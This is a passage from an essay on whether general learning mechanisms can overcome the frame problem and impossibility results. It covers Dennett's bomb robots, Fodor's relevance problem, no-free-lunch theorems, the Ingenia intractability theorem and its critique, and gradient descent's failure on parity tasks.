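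Reiter also found a solution that stays within classical logic, which Brachman and Levesque work through. For each property, the programmer collects all the actions that can make it true and all those that can make it false, and assumes that nothing else affects it. For colour, the result is:

x has colour c after an action if and only if

- the action was painting x with colour c, or
- x already had colour c, and the action was not painting x a different colour.

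When the robot paints the object blue, the object becomes blue by the first condition. Moving it to the garden is not painting, so by the second condition it stays blue. The same statement covers the robot's other 18 actions without naming them. This kind of statement is called a successor state axiom, and the household robot needs one for each of its 50 properties. The robot also needs 20 statements, one for each action, saying when the action is possible, and some routine statements that actions with different names are different actions. The successor state axioms stay short because each mentions only the few actions that affect its property.

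Reiter's solution saves a great deal of writing, but the programmer still has to know the subject beforehand, including every way a colour can change. If the robot moves the object into a pot of paint, the axiom will give the wrong colour until somebody adds that case.

Thielscher's *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (1999) distinguishes the problem of representing what stays the same from the problem of inferring it. With successor state axioms, a program may still have to carry forward each unchanged property separately, which could take nearly 500 steps for 50 properties and ten actions. Thielscher instead treats the whole situation as a single expression. An action deletes some parts of it and adds others, and the program doesn't have to process the rest. Some cases are still hard, such as simultaneous actions and indirect effects, but the technical problem is "more-or-less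 solved", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Hayes insisted that even an infinitely fast computer would have this problem, because someone would still have to decide which axioms to give it. He was annoyed that philosophers used the name for something else. Stephens (2008), in *How to Stop Thinking*, quotes his complaint that Jerry Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas".

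### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the name "frame problem" for a broader problem, which he introduced with a story. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but it hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon will also bring the bomb, and the bomb goes off.

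The designers decide that a robot must deduce the side effects of its plans. Their next model, R1D1, proves that pulling out the wagon would not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels would turn more times than the wagon has wheels. All its deductions are correct, but it has no reason to consider the bomb before the walls.

So the designers add a method for labelling implications as relevant or irrelevant. The new robot, R2D1, sits outside the room and does nothing. When they shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications that it has found to be irrelevant and put on a list. The bomb goes off again. Labelling doesn't help, because the robot has to derive and examine each implication before it can label it, which is more work than R1D1 was doing.

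A successful robot would ignore most of what it knows without looking at it first. Dennett cites Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of artificial intelligence, who argued that adding axioms cannot achieve this in ordinary logic, because axioms only permit further conclusions. Axioms about relevance would leave all the unwanted conclusions in place and add new ones about their irrelevance.

Programmers get round the problem in practice with what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard updates its records of where the cup is and what the cupboard contains, and leaves the rest alone. This is quick however much the robot knows. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the robot now has the wrong location for the spoon. R1 made the same mistake with the bomb. The strategy limits the work by assuming that someone has already identified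 the side effects that matter.

People make such mistakes too. For example, they work out how to move a piano and then get stuck on an obstacle they could have foreseen. Dennett suggests that people get by because they check their progress and remember stories about others who went wrong. A theory of relevance therefore has to explain only a fallible ability, but that ability still includes recalling the right story at the right time.

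More knowledge would not have saved the robots. Dennett imagines a version of R1D1 that knows the exact probability of every effect of its plan. It knows there is a 0.7864 chance that the wheels will make an audible noise, a 0.999996 chance that there will be no live elephants in the room, and a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others before time runs out.

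### Why anything might matter

Fodor thought that modules handle perception, but that people can draw on anything they know when deciding what to believe. Nobody can say in advance which facts will be relevant. Botany can bear on astronomy, for example, because tree rings preserve traces of ancient solar storms. A reasoner who takes this seriously faces what Fodor called "Hamlet's problem", the problem of when to stop thinking.

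Fodor also held that how well the evidence supports a belief depends on the whole system of beliefs. In the nineteenth century, astronomers saw Uranus stray from its predicted path, inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, but the hypothesis of an unseen planet failed, and a new theory of gravity later explained its orbit. The two hypotheses look much alike on their own. Which explanation is better in each case depends on how it fits with the rest of physics.

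*Yes, it does*, a reply to Fodor's book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), distinguishes two worries. The first is how a mind finds the relevant beliefs. The second is how a computation that works on the form of individual sentences could respond to a property of the whole system, such as its simplicity. Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, replies that the mind can be a computational system without having the architecture of a Turing machine, the simple step-by-step computer on which Fodor's argument is based. This reply is promising for the second worry, because in a network where many units influence one another at once, the result can depend on all of them. But such a network still needs some way to give the important things more weight.

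The difficulty is determining which information is relevant, not accessing a vast store of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a search engine can search billions of pages in a fraction of a second and find every one that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin". It uses an index prepared in advance, but a person chose the two words. A mind would have to work out for itself that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task.

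### Who sends the problem to the right module?

A module that handles one kind of problem using only its own information has much less to search. Fodor replied that something must first assign each problem to a module. For example, at a football match, Tooby and Cosmides's frames for physical objects and for coalitions both apply to the same visual input. If the mechanism that chooses between them can use anything the person knows, it is a general mechanism and has the relevance problem. If it is itself a module, something else has to select its inputs. The regress could end at the senses if each module's inputs had a distinctive look or sound, but Fodor doubted that something like cheating in a social exchange has one.

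One way to avoid the regress is to do without a sorter. Barrett and Kurzban's modules, for example, recognise their own inputs by form. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues in *In Defense of Massive Modularity* that when several modules respond at once, they compete for limited processing resources, and the outcome can depend on something as crude as which information is most salient.

In Sperber's example, he wakes up, sees that the street is wet and infers that it has rained. But cleaners wash the street on the first of every month, and if he remembers this and knows that today is the first, he won't infer rain. Sperber argues that no higher process has to search his memory for exceptions. With the date and the wet street both active in his mind, the cleaning schedule may become salient enough to get the mental resources it needs. The mind as a whole would then respond to context, although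 each of its inferences is a simple local step.

Sperber presents this as a line of investigation Fodor had overlooked, not as a finished theory. It shows that a mind needs no central judge of relevance. However, the example assumes that the date is already active. If it were not, Sperber would need to explain why the wet street brings to mind the date and not elephants. Learned associations could explain this, if he has often seen wet streets on cleaning days. But then experience would explain much of why the date comes to mind, and the facts in a general reasoner's memory could compete for attention in the same way.

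Carruthers, whose premises underlie the tractability argument for modules, relies on frugal search. He draws on research into rules of thumb that require very little information to make a decision. For example, someone asked which of two foreign cities is larger can, if they recognize only one name, choose that city without searching further. Such rules often work well because they fit patterns in the environment, such as people's tendency to hear more about large cities. On his view, flexible reasoning comes from many frugal modules working together, with natural language playing a central part.

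Fodor replied that a rule for stopping a search early does not explain how the search came to be in the right place. Even Stephens, who defends Carruthers, worries that the account may be circular, because it appeals to context to explain how people retrieve relevant memories. The city rule works only for questions about size and similar matters, so something has to select it. But the selection need not be clever, since a learner who has answered many such questions could come to use the rule whenever a question resembles the earlier ones, without reviewing the alternatives.

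Samuels returned to the subject in 2005, in *The Complexity of Cognition*, and argued that even a successful account of frugal search would not support modules over general mechanisms, since a general mechanism can search frugally too. Computer scientists routinely make hard problems manageable with approximations and search heuristics. Most of these techniques do not depend on restricting the information a mechanism can use, though their existence does not explain how people search so well.

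### Skill and the regress of contexts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, thought that the search for relevant facts should never begin. Suppose programmers give a robot rules about what matters in each context. When the robot takes a cup from a cupboard, what matters depends on whether it is making tea or cleaning the cupboard. The robot has to notice the relevant features to recognise the context, but which features are relevant depends on a wider context, and so on without end.

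Dreyfus believed that skilled people escape this regress because practice changes how they see situations, and they respond directly to what they see instead of inferring what matters from stored facts. He drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, for whom everyday skill comes before detached reasoning. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, summarises Dreyfus as holding that the frame problem comes partly from assuming that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour.

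Dreyfus looked to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman for a possible mechanism. In Freeman's account, experience gives the brain a repertoire of attractors, which are stable patterns of activity it tends to settle into. A new situation moves the brain towards one of these patterns, and so towards a type of response, without it having to search through a list of facts. Dreyfus was less impressed by the robots that Rodney Brooks built to work without a central model of the world. He objected that they reacted to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changes in what those features meant.

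This is a plausible account of making tea in one's own kitchen. It is less convincing for unfamiliar problems, such as getting a piano upstairs, where people do stop and think. Dreyfus held that people can step back and work out what is relevant because they are familiar with how things behave, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that he does not explain how familiarity makes this possible when relevance is so open-ended.

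For familiar tasks, Dreyfus's account moves the difficulty from the moment of action to earlier practice. If practice alone can teach a learner what to respond to, that counts against Tooby and Cosmides's argument, because experience would supply what they say the architecture must provide. A trained neural network fits Dreyfus's description better than the logic programs he attacked do, since training changes how it responds and it has no list of facts to consult. Experiments are needed to find out whether it picks out what matters in an unfamiliar setting.

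### Is relevance beyond computation?

In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), the biologist Johannes Jaeger, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues go further than Dreyfus, arguing that no algorithm can completely capture how living things determine what is relevant. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, but an organism often has to turn an ill-defined situation into such a problem before it can apply any rules. They attribute this ability to all organisms, even bacteria, and trace it to the way living things maintain themselves and adapt to their surroundings.

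The argument draws attention to how engineers choose a program's inputs, possible outputs and measure of success, a step that is easy to miss because it usually happens before the program runs. But "not computable" normally has a strict meaning. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, and he could prove it because the question is exactly defined. If relevance cannot be defined exactly, as Jaeger and colleagues maintain, nobody can prove a result of that kind about it. Their argument may show that nobody can write down complete rules of relevance in advance, which is a weaker conclusion.

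An algorithm can produce a system that responds to what is relevant without containing rules of relevance. The rule for gradient descent fits on one line and contains nothing about any particular subject, but after training, a network responds strongly to some features and hardly at all to others. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the engineers and the people who wrote the training text had already settled what mattered, so the problem had only been relocated. That suspicion is reasonable, but it concerns where a particular system's abilities came from and doesn't establish a limit on computation. Organisms also misjudge relevance, so a machine could match them without capturing it completely.

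### Which frame problem does the argument need?

Tooby and Cosmides derive the name "frame problem" from the frames that sort a situation into kinds of things, but Dennett traces it to frame axioms. Frames in the first sense are associated with Minsky and are one proposed solution to the broader problem. They are stereotypes of situations that direct a program's attention to some features and lead it to treat the rest as normal.

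The mistake about the name is minor, but that solution has a weakness that matters to their argument. Dennett reports that programs with frames do well as long as the world fits their stereotypes. When it doesn't, they typically cannot recover and behave like insects stuck in a fixed routine until a designer adds something for the new case. He compares this patching to natural selection and describes frames as an attempt to "pre-solve" the problems a system is likely to meet. Evolved frames could likewise direct attention well where ancestral conditions recur, but they offer no obvious help with a battery, a wagon and a bomb. Tooby and Cosmides allow for mechanisms that build new frames, but these mechanisms would have to cope with situations that evolution had not prepared them for.

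They also treat the frame problem as the same difficulty that linguists call the poverty of the stimulus and perception researchers call underdetermination. In these cases, too many hypotheses fit the data. The newcomer with sixteen mushroom reports has that difficulty but no relevance problem. The reports contain only 80 facts about features and sixteen verdicts, so the newcomer can go through them all but will still face a tie over the seventeenth mushroom. Dennett's robot with perfect probabilities, by contrast, has no hypotheses left to choose between but too many facts to go through.

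The two difficulties are related, though, because both depend on the choice of categories. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. The solutions in logic rely on that assumption, which holds only for someone who describes the world in suitable terms. Similarly, a preference for short rules helps only a newcomer who has noted suitable features. Both cases support Tooby and Cosmides's point that a learner needs some categories to begin with, but again leave open how specific those categories must be.

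Hayes's infinitely fast computer is a useful way to separate the problems:

| Problem | Question | Would unlimited speed solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical frame problem | How can a logic express what an action leaves unchanged without listing it? | No |
| Underdetermination | Which of the hypotheses that fit the data should a learner adopt? | No |
| Fodor's whole-system problem | How well does a belief fit with everything else? | Not without a standard of fit |
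| Relevance problem | Which of the available facts matter to this task? | Yes, if the system can recognise a relevant fact when it examines one |
| Combinatorial explosion | Which of the possible actions or hypotheses will succeed? | Yes, if the system can recognise success |

Tooby and Cosmides can support their claim that nothing can learn without bias by appealing to underdetermination alone. To support their claim that a general mechanism would be too slow, they have to appeal to one of the problems that unlimited speed would solve. If they appeal to the frame problem, they have to use the relevance problem, and also show that specialised rules can solve it quickly enough and general methods cannot.

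They cite Fodor's 1983 book when they introduce the frame problem, but he drew a conclusion from the problem that conflicts with theirs. He argued that because anything may turn out to be relevant, reasoning cannot consist of modules. If he is right about relevance, built-in rules about predators, mates and food will sometimes exclude the fact that matters. If relevance is regular enough for such rules to work, a general learner may be able to pick up the same regularities from experience. Natural selection had many lifetimes to find them, so the important question is how much experience a single learner would need.

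## Two impossibility theorems and what they leave open

How much experience a learner needs is partly a mathematical question, and two theorems seem to support Tooby and Cosmides. The first, from the 1990s, limits the information that past cases can provide about new ones. The second, from 2024, limits how quickly any computation could turn examples of human behaviour into a machine that behaves like a human. Both theorems hold, but they cover a far wider range of worlds than the one in which people and machines learn.

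### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert proved the best-known of the "no free lunch" theorems. It concerns problems in which a learner sees some labelled cases and has to sort the rest into two classes. Averaged over all such problems, every learner is 50 per cent accurate on the unseen cases, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). A learner here is any procedure that turns examples into predictions, so the theorem applies equally to a neural network, an evolved module and a coin toss.

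The proof shows that the tie over the seventeenth mushroom holds for every learner. If two rules differ only on an unseen case, a learner makes the same prediction under both, so it is right under one and wrong under the other.

Suppose a learner sees three binary digits and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-digit sequences. A learner that always repeats the last digit is right about eight of them, such as 0000 and 0011, and one that always predicts a change is right about the other eight, such as 0001 and 0101. But if digits in the learner's world repeat nine times out of ten, the first learner scores 90 per cent and the second 10 per cent.

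Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, trace the theorem to an inner product, which means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In simplified form:

average accuracy = sum over all rules of (probability that the world follows the rule × learner's accuracy under the rule)

A learner's expected accuracy on unseen cases depends on how likely the world is to follow each possible rule and how accurate the learner is under each one. The learner's design affects only its accuracy under each rule. Wolpert's average treats all rules as equally likely, which makes expected accuracy one half for any learner. If some rules are more likely than others, a learner can do well by being accurate under the likely ones.

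Giving every rule the same probability is a strong assumption, although it may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. It is equivalent to tossing a fair coin to label each case separately. The newcomer could then learn nothing about the next mushroom on wood from a thousand safe ones, because its label would depend on a fresh toss.

The theorem supports Tooby and Cosmides's weakest claim, that nothing can learn without bias, but it doesn't favour specialised learners over general ones. A module for recognising snakes also averages 50 per cent over all possible worlds, since in most of those worlds snakes have nothing in common. Natural selection does no better, because it too relies on what worked before. Tooby and Cosmides avoid this result by assuming that ancestral conditions recur, and a defender of general learning can likewise assume that the world has some regularity.

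Goldblum and colleagues attribute a different no free lunch theorem, which involves no averaging, to the textbook writers Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. Under this theorem, for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly although another learner does perfectly. This rules out a learner that succeeds at everything, but it does not show how common the bad tasks are or whether anyone will ever meet one.

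### Why real data are different

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the problems people care about are very different from a series of coin tosses. They measure the difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is usually about as long as a list of the results. Simple strings are rare because there are few short programs. Fewer than one string in a million has a program 21 or more binary digits shorter than itself.

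The researchers tested whether real labels are simple by using trained networks to compress them. If a network gives the correct label a probability of p, a standard coding method can record that label in about log₂(1/p) binary digits, or bits. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct one of two labels for each of 50,000 pictures. Each label then takes about 0.15 bits instead of 1, and the whole set about 7,600 bits instead of 50,000. Decoding the labels also requires the network, so this method saves space only if the network itself can be stored in fewer than about 42,400 bits.

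Goldblum and colleagues therefore compressed the networks as well and included their size in the total. The total was still much smaller than the uncompressed labels for most of the tables of data they tried, and for two standard collections of small photographs. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much. The researchers proved that a classifier can save at most about as many bits on random labels as it takes to describe the classifier. One that takes 10,000 bits to describe could save about 1 per cent on a million random yes/no labels, by memorising some of them.

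This is good evidence that Wolpert's average is the wrong one for such data. It is weaker evidence about the world in general, because people compiled the data. Somebody chose each table's columns, probably expecting them to matter, and the photographs show things that already have names.

### One preference for many subjects

If data from many subjects are simple, a single preference for simple rules could help with all of them. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues took tables about subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks to classify the pictures. These networks are designed for photographs, so they treat neighbouring pixels as related and apply the same filters across the whole picture. Neither assumption makes sense for a table, where column order is arbitrary, but the networks still classified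 unseen rows well.

The researchers attribute nearly all of this success to a preference for simple rules. Their reason is a formula that limits how much worse a rule can do on new cases than on the examples:

error on new cases ≤ error on examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is the number of bits needed to state the rule, n is the number of examples, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The compressed networks were small enough that the formula gave values close to the measured errors.

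The formula also bears on combinatorial explosion. There are about 10^30 possible black-and-white pictures of 100 pixels, and a learner with no preference among rules would learn nothing about the rest from those it had seen. But if a rule that takes 200 bits to state fits 30,000 randomly chosen examples, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that it will be wrong about fewer than 5 per cent of new pictures from the same source. This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of pixels or on what the rule is about.

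There are 2^200 rules of that length, yet a few tens of thousands of examples are enough, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. Goldblum and colleagues apply the same reasoning to engineers who choose a network by trial and error. Even if the engineers compared 100 million models on 20,000 test cases, the top model's test score would have a better than 99 per cent chance of being within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. An enormous hypothesis space is therefore not in itself a reason to expect learning to need vast amounts of data.

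### Measuring the preference in networks

Those results show that simple rules would work, but not that networks tend to find them. Goldblum and colleagues measured this tendency in language models, using number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as i goes from 0 to 3. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to more complex sequences, and this bias toward simple sequences was stronger in its larger versions.

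A learner needs a preference this steep because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. If the preference fell off only gradually with length, the many complicated formulas would together outweigh the few simple ones.

GPT-3 could have learned the preference from its training text, so the researchers also tested copies of an earlier model, GPT-2, with random weights. Each copy produced one sequence of ten binary digits. Sequences that repeated a short unit, such as 0101010101, came up far more often than they would by chance, and frequency again fell exponentially with complexity. The untrained copies therefore already preferred simple sequences, though less strongly than trained ones. They could even be used to continue a new sequence, provided it was simple.

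Repeating a digit is very different from finding the rule behind a set of photographs, but the experiment shows that part of the preference comes from the network's design and exists before the network has seen any data. Goldblum and colleagues think that design also matters more than the training method in trained networks. They cite other researchers who got good results without the usual random selection of examples at each training step, and even without gradient descent.

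However, the rules that are simple for a network may not be the ones that are simple for a programmer. A transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out many short programs, and gradient descent can fail to learn parity, even though the rule takes only one line to state.

Wilson's penalised polynomials kept every curve available but favoured the simpler ones. Wilson and the paper's other authors applied the same idea to image recognition. They took a small network that did better on small collections of photographs and a large one that did better on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They blended the two networks' outputs, with a penalty on the large network's share. The blend did well on both small and large collections, so nobody had to choose a network to suit the amount of data, although a person still had to choose which network to treat as the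 simple one.

### Does simplicity count as content?

Tooby and Cosmides held that a perfectly general problem-solver could rely only on what is true in any conceivable universe. By that standard, a learner that prefers simple rules is not perfectly general. It assumes something about the world, because Wolpert's theorem covers countless universes in which that preference is useless.

But Tooby and Cosmides meant content about particular subjects, and a preference that applies equally to airline delays and photographs is not about any particular subject. If such a preference is enough for learning, their fifth step fails, because a general method has more to work with than they allowed.

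Their better reply is that simplicity depends on vocabulary. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the no free lunch theorems as a formal version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle. Goodman invented the word "grue" for green things examined before a certain date and blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about later ones. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but in a language with "grue" and a matching word "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue", the definition of "green" would need a date.

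Kolmogorov complexity partly resolves this. Switching from one programming language to another changes the complexity of any data by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. With millions of examples, that amount hardly matters. With sixteen mushrooms, it could easily determine which rule looks simplest. Vocabulary therefore matters most when examples are few, as they are for the animals Tooby and Cosmides had in mind, which cannot risk many mistakes.

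Simplicity is best regarded as a bias about the world in general rather than as content in their sense. This bias answers their argument when the learner has plenty of data, but a learner with little data may also need a vocabulary that already suits the subject. The table experiment suggests that the vocabulary need not suit the subject closely, though it doesn't show how many fewer examples a better-suited network would have needed.

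### The Ingenia theorem

The formula for errors applies to a rule that the learner has already found, but nobody could find one by trying all 2^200 rules of 200 bits. A learner might therefore have enough data to identify a good rule but not enough time to find it.

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her co-authors believe this obstacle makes human-like machine learning infeasible. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), they accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle think as people do. But they deny that engineers could produce such a machine in practice by training it on human behaviour.

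To make the claim precise, they imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the behaviour of people in them. Her problem, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

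Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

In this formula, s is a randomly drawn situation, n is the length of its description in bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset a person might show in that situation. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat chance.

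This is a very weak requirement. If two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, chance is 25 per cent. The margin over chance can shrink as situations become longer, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With a margin of 1/n² and situations of 100 bits, a program that was right 25.01 per cent of the time would meet the requirement. Dr Ingenia's method can also fail on most attempts, if its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

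The Ingenia theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

The proof is a reduction, which means it shows that a fast method for this problem would also provide a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. The input to Perfect-vs-Chance is a set of samples of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than guessing. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so different. Like most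 results of this kind, his depends on the widely believed but unproved conjecture that a large family of hard problems known as NP has no fast general solution.

Suppose now that Dr Ingenia did have a fast method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run her method on samples to obtain a program, and test the program on fresh samples.
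3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program does noticeably better than chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

If a perfect program exists, Dr Ingenia's method will beat chance on at least some runs. If no program of the permitted size can beat chance, no run will. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so she cannot have a fast method.

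Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look impressive but will behave wrongly in exponentially many situations. They extend the argument to single abilities such as language and reasoning, and argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because putting the pieces together would be intractable. They also think that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it hard enough.

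### Human behaviour or any behaviour at all

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects that the proof uses the symbol D for two different things. D is introduced as the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method that learned human behaviour might fail completely on such data. Step 2 of the procedure would then produce useless programs, and there would be no contradiction.

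The proof does work if Dr Ingenia's method has to succeed on every distribution that a computer can sample quickly. But then the theorem is about learning arbitrary rules from examples, and computer scientists have long known that some rules are easy to compute but infeasible to learn.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by applying the proof to images. The mathematics doesn't depend on the data being about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs" and prove in the same way that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. Neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. The same proof would also cover telling dark images from bright ones, which a program can do by averaging the pixel values and checking whether the result is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The argument must contain an error, because it implies that this simple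 task is infeasible.

I think the objection is decisive against the paper's main claim.

Intractability is a property of a whole family of problems. For any one distribution that a program can reproduce, there is a trivial "learner" that has the program built in and prints it without looking at any data. Van Rooij and her co-authors assume that such a program exists for human behaviour. Nobody knows how to write it, but a learner could have part of the solution built in, as biases that suit human behaviour and would be useless for most of the data in Perfect-vs-Chance. Tooby and Cosmides thought evolution gave children biases of this kind.

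The authors' closest thing to an answer is that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is far too weak, because it still admits data full of ungrammatical strings that no human would produce. His objection has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a later article from van Rooij's group, restates the theorem's conclusion without discussing the objection.

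One could try to repair the proof by arguing that parts of human behaviour are unlearnable. With pen and paper, people can carry out almost any algorithm, including a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that a tiny change gives an unrelated result. Like the silent lock, such a function gives no sign that a guess is nearly correct. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, the task is impossible but also uninteresting, and a human observer would fail too.

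The low bar is another problem for this repair. Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat chance on average over situations, so it could guess in all the hard ones and still pass by doing well in some easy ones. If the behaviours are typed replies, chance is close to zero, because nearly all strings of letters are gibberish. A language model that replied sensibly to one message in a hundred would be far above chance. Strictly, the bar concerns what happens as situations grow longer without limit, so no test of a single system can show whether it passes. But for the same reason, the theorem cannot predict how many mistakes a particular system will make.

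### The worst case and the world we have

A proof of intractability normally concerns the worst case. It shows that every fast method fails on some problems in a family, but not whether those are the problems people need to solve. Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia theorem to a mistake about satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each of a set of variables so that a list of conditions all hold. The problem is intractable in general, on the usual assumptions, but a fast method always works if each condition involves only two variables. Someone with a particular list therefore has to look at its structure before concluding that it is hard.

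Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. This doesn't prove that a machine can learn human behaviour efficiently, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. The structure might be of a kind that no feasible method can find.

Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) applies the same distinction to Fodor's argument about relevance. The frame problem may be intractable in general, but nobody claims that people always solve it exactly, so we can learn little from its worst cases about the rougher task people perform.

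Guerzhoy also argues from evolution that if no physical process could feasibly produce creatures with human language, then either their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident or the conjecture behind such hardness results is false. He would sooner doubt the conjecture. A less drastic response is to doubt that producing such creatures was intractable. Evolution did not have to match a target chosen beforehand, and one success on one planet is compatible with any worst-case theorem. A separate hardness proof addresses whether evolution could feasibly have found a modular mind.

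Even real worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how capable a system can become. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues that people who use complexity theory to predict weak AI overlook additional resources, constant-factor speedups, and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

The 10^120 sequences in the hour of behaviour are also a worst case, because a learner would have to check them all only if nothing in the world guided its search. To find out how much guidance the world gives, one has to measure how much data and computation a learner needs as particular tasks get harder.

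## Learning parity, where gradient descent fails

In a parity task, the examples give a learner almost no guidance until it has the whole solution. Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits, and somebody has secretly chosen ten positions. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees strings with their answers and has to predict the answers for new ones. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose the ten positions.

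Sixty examples will almost certainly rule out every subset but the right one, since each eliminates about half of the wrong ones. But a learner that checks subsets one by one has 17 trillion to get through, and, as with the silent lock, nothing indicates when it is close. Suppose it has nine positions right and one wrong. Its prediction is wrong whenever the bit it missed differs from the bit it included by mistake, which happens half the time. It therefore scores 50 per cent, the same as a guess with all ten positions wrong.

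### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

Gradient descent does not guess subsets, so it might still find some useful slope to follow. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, examined how much the gradient would change if a different secret rule were producing the answers. For a set of candidate rules that are all uncorrelated with one another, they proved that

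variance of the gradient across the rules ≤ G² / number of rules

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. Parities over different subsets are uncorrelated, since any two of them agree on exactly half of all strings. With 1.7 × 10^13 candidates, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically no larger than G divided by four million. The rest would be the same whichever ten bits were secret.

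The slope for each weight depends on how well some function of the input correlates with the answers. A function's squared correlations with rules that are uncorrelated with one another add up to a limited total, so it can't correlate strongly with many of them. With 17 trillion such rules, the average squared correlation is almost zero.

In practice, a network estimates its gradient from a sample, which adds random error. With a million examples, the error is roughly G divided by a thousand, far larger than the signal. Reducing the error to the size of the signal would take about as many examples as there are subsets.

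The theorem applies to any architecture, so a larger network doesn't help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained a network wide enough to represent the parity of any secret subset. At around 30 bits, it did no better than chance in a reasonable time.

Computer scientists reach a similar conclusion by studying "statistical query" learners, whose queries return only averages over examples, each with a small error. Gradient descent is close to this, because a gradient is an average. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that about k log n examples contain enough information to find k secret bits among n, but that such a learner needs on the order of n^k queries to find them, so the obstacle is how it uses its data.

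### How networks learn the small cases

Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks learn parity when the strings are short and few of the bits are secret. They trained 15 kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits (n), of which two, three or four (k) were secret. With a suitable step size, at least a fifth of the runs in every configuration reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps needed grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, close to the theoretical limit.

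Accuracy usually stayed near chance for most of the training and then rose suddenly. Two results suggest that the rise did not come from a random search. Such a search is more likely to finish at the very start than at any later point, yet none of a million runs finished early. How long a run took also depended mainly on its starting weights, and much less on which examples the network saw.

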